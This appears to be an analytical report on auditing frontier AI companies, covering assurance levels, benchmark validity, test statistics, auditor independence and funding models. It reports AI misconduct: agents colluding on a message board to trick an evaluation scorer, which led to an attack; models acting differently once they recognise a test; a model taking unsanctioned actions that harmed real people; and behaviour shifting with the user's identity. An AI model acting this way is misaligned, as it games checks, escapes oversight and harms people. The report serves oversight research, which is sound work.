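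More technical versions use secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer chip that protect data while the chip processes it. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing power to be practical at scale.

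Auditors can also hide unusual pieces of text, known as canaries, among their test questions. If a later model reproduces the text, the company has probably trained on the test.

Some measures that protect one side harm the other. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe outside evaluators at work. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying secrets, but would also learn what the evaluator was looking for, and staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague. If an enclave releases only an agreed score, the auditor can't follow up on a strange result. No secure environment can ensure that a model behaves the same way during a test as it would in ordinary use.

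### Four ways to miss the larger risk

Even auditors with good access can make abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a misleading picture of the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. A developer may have dozens of models, including unfinished versions, internal tools and special editions for large customers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An auditor could have examined every OpenAI product on sale that month without coming across it.

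"Configuration drift" happens when the model stays the same but the settings around it change. Suppose an auditor finds in March that an office assistant can't leak customers' files because it has no connection to the internet. In April the company switches on web browsing, which makes the auditor's conclusion false. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That can be true only while customers use the configuration the auditor tested.

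Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. The Hugging Face attack is a partial example, since a single agent might have been dangerous by itself. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes how the agents used their message board largely to discuss ways to trick the automated scorer in ExploitGym, a test they were taking. The attack grew out of this effort and seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. Testing one agent could not have shown what a large group would do with a shared message board.

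The last error is to assume that a company is secure because its product is. An auditor might spend a month attacking a chatbot's public interface and fail to get in, while any of several employees could carry the model's weights out of the data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to consider a company's AI systems, computing hardware and management together. For instance, unexplained activity on the hardware could point to an undisclosed model.

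### From limited assurance to AAL-4

No auditor can check everything, so established auditing distinguishes limited assurance from reasonable assurance. Limited assurance requires less work, and accountants usually conclude that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects.

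Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea in their four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 provides limited assurance, and AAL-2 corresponds roughly to reasonable assurance. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further because they are meant to catch deliberate deception. Each level in the table includes the access given at the levels listed above it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness forecast in January 2026 |
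|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly black-box access to several versions of a model, plus its written reasoning; some documents, written statements and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
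| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
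| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; full training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
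| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several separately chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is the evidence the auditor relies on. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, while an AAL-2 auditor starts from the company's documents but bases the conclusions mainly on direct evidence. At AAL-3 the auditor can look anywhere, but Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious outsider still shouldn't rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for cases in which the auditor must assume the company will cheat whenever it can, as governments might when they verify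 an agreement with a rival state.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an example, they suggest defining a leading company as one that produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A company that advertises a "successful audit" without giving the level may therefore be describing work that wouldn't qualify as an audit in accounting.

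The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that the lower ones may be too low for some work. SC Magazine UK reported that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided. That amount, which excludes wages, falls within the estimated cost range for an entire AAL-1 audit, though investigating a complicated attack may need more computing power than a routine audit.

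The forecast for AAL-2 also looks too optimistic. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. In October, Reuters found that companies and auditors were still negotiating over trade secrets and that there were no agreed standards for independent reviews. In late November, Goyal and colleagues wrote that the dispute over how much access auditors should get was unresolved.

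Some parts of AAL-2 exist. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, for example, went beyond testing a model. A company might also have hosted an AAL-2 audit under a confidential contract, and a very willing company could perhaps host one now. But the conditions that Brundage and colleagues set for their forecast hadn't been met by the autumn. If AAL-2 is late, the 2027 dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are doubtful too, since those levels also need technology that auditors haven't yet tried on a large scale.

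### One release gate, two audits

Suppose a developer has a release gate, a check that every model must pass before launch. Under its policy, a model may launch only if it completes fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks and the head of safety then signs a form. The developer launches a new model on 5 March and announces that it followed this policy.

An AAL-1 auditor has three weeks to check this claim. The auditor reads the policy and the signed form, which is dated 3 March and gives a score of 14%. Two managers explain how the process works, and the company states in writing that it followed the process. The auditor also runs some separate hacking tests and finds nothing alarming.

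This auditor can reasonably conclude, "We found nothing that contradicts the company's statement that it followed its release gate." It shouldn't write "The company followed its release gate", because the form, the explanation and the statement all came from the company.

An AAL-2 auditor has several months and can test the claim more directly. The auditor reruns a sample of the hacking tasks and gets 15%, close to the company's figure. The computer logs show that the original tests finished before the head of safety signed. The auditor interviews the head of safety and the engineers separately, looks for objections in the company's records, and checks that the model on sale is the one the engineers tested. If everything agrees, the auditor can report, to use Brundage and colleagues' example wording, that the team "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

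The AAL-2 auditor might instead discover that engineers gave the model more training on 4 March to improve its coding. The form is genuine and nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the company launched a version of the model that had never been through the gate. The AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed this.

The AAL-2 conclusion still covers only one launch, and a company that forged its logs well enough could fool the auditor. Neither auditor has shown that 20% is a safe limit, because they would need a standard from outside the company to do so.

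### When a conclusion expires

A finding that the developer followed its gate in March applies only to March, but customers want to know about the model they are using today, which the company may have changed since. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changes significantly, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until an auditor reviews it again.

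How often auditors should review something depends on how quickly it changes. Management, security and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A major training run, a new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. A company can change a model's filters, tools and instructions at any time, so only automated monitoring can keep up with those changes.

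Under a similar rule in aviation, a firm must ask for its certificate to be amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies may update their products far more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Auditors could not keep up if every small update required one, but if only new models did, a company could connect an old model to a bank account without another audit.

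Someone also has to notice when an audited system changes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors about upcoming changes, but this relies on the companies being honest and attentive. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that might reveal from a model's answers that its weights have changed, but few have studied whether such methods could also detect new instructions or a weaker filter. In the meantime, auditors can put a fixed expiry date on their conclusions. This doesn't detect changes, but the conclusions expire even if the company reports nothing.

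## How far the tests can be trusted

An audit's conclusion can be wrong from the start if its tests measured the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. An honesty test made up of trivia questions, for example, may measure only general knowledge. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles real use. A model that answers single questions safely may still respond unsafely two hours into a conversation with a distressed user. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to safeguard both kinds of validity and to choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company picked.

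### What benchmarks measure

Many AI tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well researchers build them. Screening narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models, which 29 expert reviewers then analysed.

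About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers often couldn't tell whether a model's two-point lead was due to chance.

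Reusing old material causes subtler problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review covers published academic benchmarks, and auditors often write private tests that may be better. But later work suggests the problem is especially serious for safety tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in the same order. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed, but tests of bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection often didn't, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

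BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes the question "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be sexist, or it may just reason badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

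Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several different things. But an audit report should name the bias test it used, because a model that passes one may fail another.

Safety benchmarks also mostly test for known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with prepared prompts, and two looked for unforeseen risks. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, so most could count a rude joke and a working bomb recipe as equal failures.

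The wording of a test can affect the result more than the choice of model. UK AISI tested whether models admit to being AI when asked, using human-written questions and realistic scenarios. Phrasing explained 26% to 37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. An auditor who used only one phrasing could easily reach the wrong conclusion about how a model treats its users.

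Tests of dangerous abilities can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 before release and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

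### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of an auditor's tests. If the tests are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The shortcut known as the rule of three is to divide three by the number of clean tests. The table applies it to a model that people use a million times a day.

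| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | About 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | About 1,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful answers. At a million uses a day, that model would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

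*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that an auditor can use a clean result to put a limit on the overall risk only with some estimate of how much harm a failure would do. A company might tolerate 3,000 clumsy translations a day, but not 3,000 deleted customer databases.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor drew the tests at random from the ways people will use the model, and that the tests are independent. Neither is usually true. Before launch there is no real use to draw from, so auditors write prompts themselves or take them from a benchmark. If they write 20 questions and reword each one 50 times, they have 1,000 tests but much less information than 1,000 independent tests would give. Attackers keep trying prompts until something works, so their prompts aren't a random sample either.

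A set of deliberately harmful prompts will probably make a model look worse than it is for ordinary customers, while a set of polite questions will make it look better than it is under attack. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that even a perfectly representative test can miss failures, because a model often receives far more queries in use than in testing.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting test results for how common each kind of request is. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95% of test prompts involving hate or toxicity and 81% of those involving violence or extremism. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14% of requests fell into the first category and 0.79% into the second. Multiplying the share of test prompts the model didn't refuse by how common such requests are gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hate and about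 150 for violence. Their published figure for violence is over seven times higher, which doesn't follow from their own formula. The adjustment helps, but it assumes that the test prompts in each category resemble real requests.

### When the model recognises the test

Test results are also a reliable guide to a model's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way in both. If a model detects that it is being tested and acts differently, 1,000 clean results show little about how it behaves in use. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model could detect those too.

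In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In separate work, UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

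A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, just as a shop assistant who wonders whether every customer is a mystery shopper may still treat them all well. To decide how far to discount a good result, an auditor needs to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does.

That information is scarce. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company published little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so neither corrects the other.

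Models can also behave badly because they believe they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In those simulations, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons.

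Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation wasn't real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary in a test could make the same mistake in real use. Signs that a model recognised a test therefore weaken good results more than bad ones. An auditor can still report that "the model attacked nobody in our tests", but should add how often the model seemed to suspect a test, and shouldn't generalise the finding to "the model doesn't attack people".

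### Who is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who is using it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and members of the general public. The model saw details such as the user's name, email address and job.

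Claude's four tasks were to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and handle borderline requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all four. In the main experiment, on two Claude Sonnet models, the average effects were small. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

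The effects were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, though the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

An average shift of one or two points wouldn't overturn most audit conclusions, though it could matter for a model close to a pass mark. The experiment also doesn't show that models were trying to deceive anyone. It is more worrying for auditors that the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the user's identity. In the main experiment, an automated judge found such mentions in 118 of 14,066 trials (less than 1%), so an auditor who read the reasoning would usually have seen no sign that the user's name had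 made a difference.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks auditors have to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads Transluce, told Krywko that reviewing random samples of AI interactions doesn't let people "anticipate new problems before they happen".

Random samples of real conversations and purpose-built tests support different kinds of conclusion. A random sample comes closest to meeting the assumptions behind the rule of three, and the model can't recognise it as an artificial test. Sampling is therefore the better way to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice today, provided the auditor can protect users' privacy. But finding no failures in 1,000 conversations is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3,000 in a million, and a sample can't include something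 nobody has tried yet. To find out whether the next model could help someone build a weapon, auditors should test it deliberately rather than wait for an example to appear in the logs. They need both kinds of evidence and should tell readers which one supports each conclusion.

### Would two auditors agree?

Even a valid test is of limited use if the result depends on who runs it. The review by Bean and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of how often experts agree. Two experts independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that score means giving the same answer about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Auditors have to judge messier evidence than these reviewers, who answered set questions about published papers, but auditors can also discuss their disagreements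 before reporting.

Repeating a test doesn't always give the same result either. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an established benchmark project, for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both had used. On ten benchmarks the average correlation was a fairly strong 0.74. On the other four it was only 0.25, probably because HELM, unlike Desai and colleagues, had shown the models worked examples first. Three models are too few for precise figures, but a formatting choice that few readers would notice seems to have changed which model came out ahead.

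Anthropic released its assessment of the Mythos 5 incident alongside UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a rare case of two organisations publishing separate analyses of the same events. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had recognised the test. Customers can expect better behaviour too if training is the reason, but the improvement may disappear outside the test if the models had recognised it. Auditors who agree on every observation could therefore still give a customer such as a hospital opposite advice.

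### Guidance on measurement

National institutes have begun to publish tools and advice that could make results easier to compare. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practices in evaluation. In June it released an engineering playbook and made parts of its evaluation software free for anyone to use and modify. The international network of institutes issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that UK AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in how evaluators test frontier models during training and evaluation.

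NIST has also worked on monitoring AI systems after launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites this work as part of a move away from relying mainly on pre-release tests. The institute still considers those tests necessary, but wants more weight on gradual launches, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This would give auditors more evidence from real use, though only after some people had already been exposed to the system.

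Shared software and instructions mostly improve reliability, the chance that a second tester gets the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that a benchmark can be reliable and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure. Two auditors who ran the bias benchmark BBQ with identical settings might report the same accuracy and both mistake poor reasoning for bias.

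## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

Two auditors can run the same tests, get the same scores and still write different reports if one of them needs the company's business. Accountants call an auditor independent in fact if outside pressures don't affect the auditor's judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about the auditor's income, investments and friendships would still trust that judgement.

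A hospital or an insurer can't directly observe whether an auditor is honest, so most independence rules restrict the auditor's circumstances, which outsiders can check. Compliance is an imperfect sign of honesty, since an honest auditor may break a rule and a dishonest one may obey them all.

### Seven threats and the usual remedies

The most obvious threat to independence is that the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, so it can pick a lenient one. Publicly traded companies usually address this by having a committee of outside directors choose the auditor, rather than the managers whose work will be checked. Frontier AI developers still make their own arrangements, and the White House accord calls for independent auditors without defining independence. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consultancy, to evaluate it from inside. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is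 funding its own independent evaluator* that the company, when announcing this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better.

An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to please the client. Accounting rules therefore limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client. Under Britain's ethical standard, a firm can't normally audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its income, or an unlisted company that provides more than 15%. The international code of ethics for accountants sets a 15% threshold for companies of wide public interest. A firm that exceeds this threshold two years running must have another accountant review the audit, and after five years it must normally give up the client.

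These limits are hard to meet in a market with few customers. A firm needs at least ten clients to stay within 10% and at least seven to stay within 15%. A specialist firm that audited all six companies in the White House pledge for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get 16.7% of its income from each and break both limits. It could add smaller developers as clients, but they would probably pay lower fees. A big consultancy would meet the limits easily because AI audits would be a small part of its business. Strict limits could therefore drive out the specialists who know the most about AI models. It might be better to start with a temporary exemption and publish each client's share of the auditor's income.

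A fee limit also doesn't address auditors' dependence on companies for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to do its most valuable work. In autumn 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries reduce this pressure with mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulatory oversight. If the law requires an audit, a company can't punish a critical auditor by going without an audit.

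An auditor that sells advice to a company it audits may end up checking its own recommendations, and may go easy on the company to protect a more valuable consulting contract. Since 2002, US law has barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from judging safeguards it had designed for a developer. Accenture has a related conflict because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, which gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

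Shareholding is the easiest threat to deal with, because a rule can ban it. US rules bar audit firms and the staff who work on an audit from owning shares in the client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The ban needs to cover individuals as well as organisations, since a researcher who leaves a developer for an evaluator may still own shares in that developer.

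Moves between auditors and the companies they audit are harder to regulate. An auditor who wants a job at the client may avoid offending a future boss, and one who used to work there may have to judge former colleagues' work. In the United States, an audit firm generally can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was reasonable, but a cooling-off period would have removed the temptation earlier. However, only a few hundred people worldwide assess frontier AI full time, and a long ban on changing sides could discourage others from joining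 them.

The last threat is familiarity. After several years with the same client, an auditor may start to accept answers that a stranger would question. The usual remedy is rotation. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must change every five years, and in the European Union, the company must normally change its audit firm after ten. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rotation would help less in AI than in accounting because there are few evaluators to rotate among, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

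### Andersen and Boeing

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, faced most of these threats at once. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. It had audited Enron since the 1980s, its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. It soon went bankrupt, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

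A 10% fee limit wouldn't have prevented this, because the $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office and for the partner who ran the account, so the limit would have had to apply to that office and partner rather than to the whole firm. Similarly, the income from one AI developer may be trivial for a consultancy as large as Accenture but very important to the team that does the evaluation.

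Andersen was a separate company that had grown too close to its client, but when certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed, the certifiers were Boeing's own employees. The US aviation regulator had delegated the work to them partly because it lacked the staff to check everything itself.

Both crashes involved software that pushed the aircraft's nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. In 2020 a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to this software in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. Some of the employees who represented the regulator knew about the result but didn't tell the regulator. Congress then required the regulator to approve the people manufacturers choose for this role, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work.

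Limits on fees, consulting and shareholding might have made Andersen a better auditor, but they would not have helped at Boeing, where the company paid the certifiers' entire salary. Fixing that required a regulator with enough engineers of its own to check the work it delegated. A government that requires AI audits but employs few AI experts could easily have the same problem, because the people best able to check a frontier model usually work for the company that made it.

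### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that auditors become more honest when someone other than the company they audit chooses and pays them comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The system already had several of the usual safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that cheated. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants still shopped around for cheap, favourable reports. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,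 although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
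2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

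Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. They found 29% of the audits there had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Under the new system, the rate of false compliance reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

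Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them. The new system therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

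The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without the repeat readings, for example, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial doesn't show who would fund such a system permanently.

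In AI too, an outside body could assign auditors, pay them a flat fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The repeat tests could be more reliable than in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions can change between visits, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor tested.

Random assignment would be much harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified for the same task. AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialities, so a random draw could send biologists to examine a company's computer security. Someone would have to match auditors to tasks, and that person could show favouritism.

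Paying auditors for accuracy also requires a right answer to check their work against. A second engineer with the same instruments can show that a pollution reading was wrong, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If an auditor's pay depended on a second expert's opinion, the auditor would have a reason to guess what that expert would say. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit test scores better than overall judgements about risk.

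Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas an AI developer under a voluntary scheme can ignore an honest report or refuse to be audited.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, audits can turn into "rubber stamping". They list several other funding sources but recommend none yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table adds assignment by a third party, which can be combined with any of the payment methods.

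| Arrangement | How it could help | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A levy on all developers | No developer pays its own auditor directly | If an industry body runs the fund, the developers still control it together, and the largest may supply most of the money |
| Payment by a regulator or government | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing a company | Politicians can cut the budget, and a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome bad news |
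| Payment by insurers | An insurer loses money if the auditor underestimates a risk | Insurers care about the losses they cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay |
| Payment by business customers in high-stakes fields | The people who rely on the audit pay for it | Each customer would prefer others to pay, and one hospital has little influence over a large developer |
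| Assignment by a third party | A company can't shop around for a lenient auditor | The third party has to know which auditors are competent, and there are few to choose from |

Credit ratings offer some indirect evidence about having the users of an audit pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if the prospect of fees influenced its judgement.

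A compulsory levy, run by a body outside the industry that also assigns the auditors, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Anthropic has proposed part of this. According to The Decoder, its suggested rules for large developers include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, meant to prevent "evaluator shopping". But neither a levy nor an assignment system lets an auditor examine a model that the developer won't share.

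### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

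Amodei's reason was that although Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic offered outside evaluators rights well beyond normal practice. They would be free to publish without its editorial control and would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Anthropic reserved the right to redact legally privileged, security-sensitive and proprietary information. By October, six METR employees had desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

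Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, objected to both the desks and the redactions. He told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays "really become part of the company", and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. He also said that if a company reserves the right to redact in its first proposal, "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, the Newcastle law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

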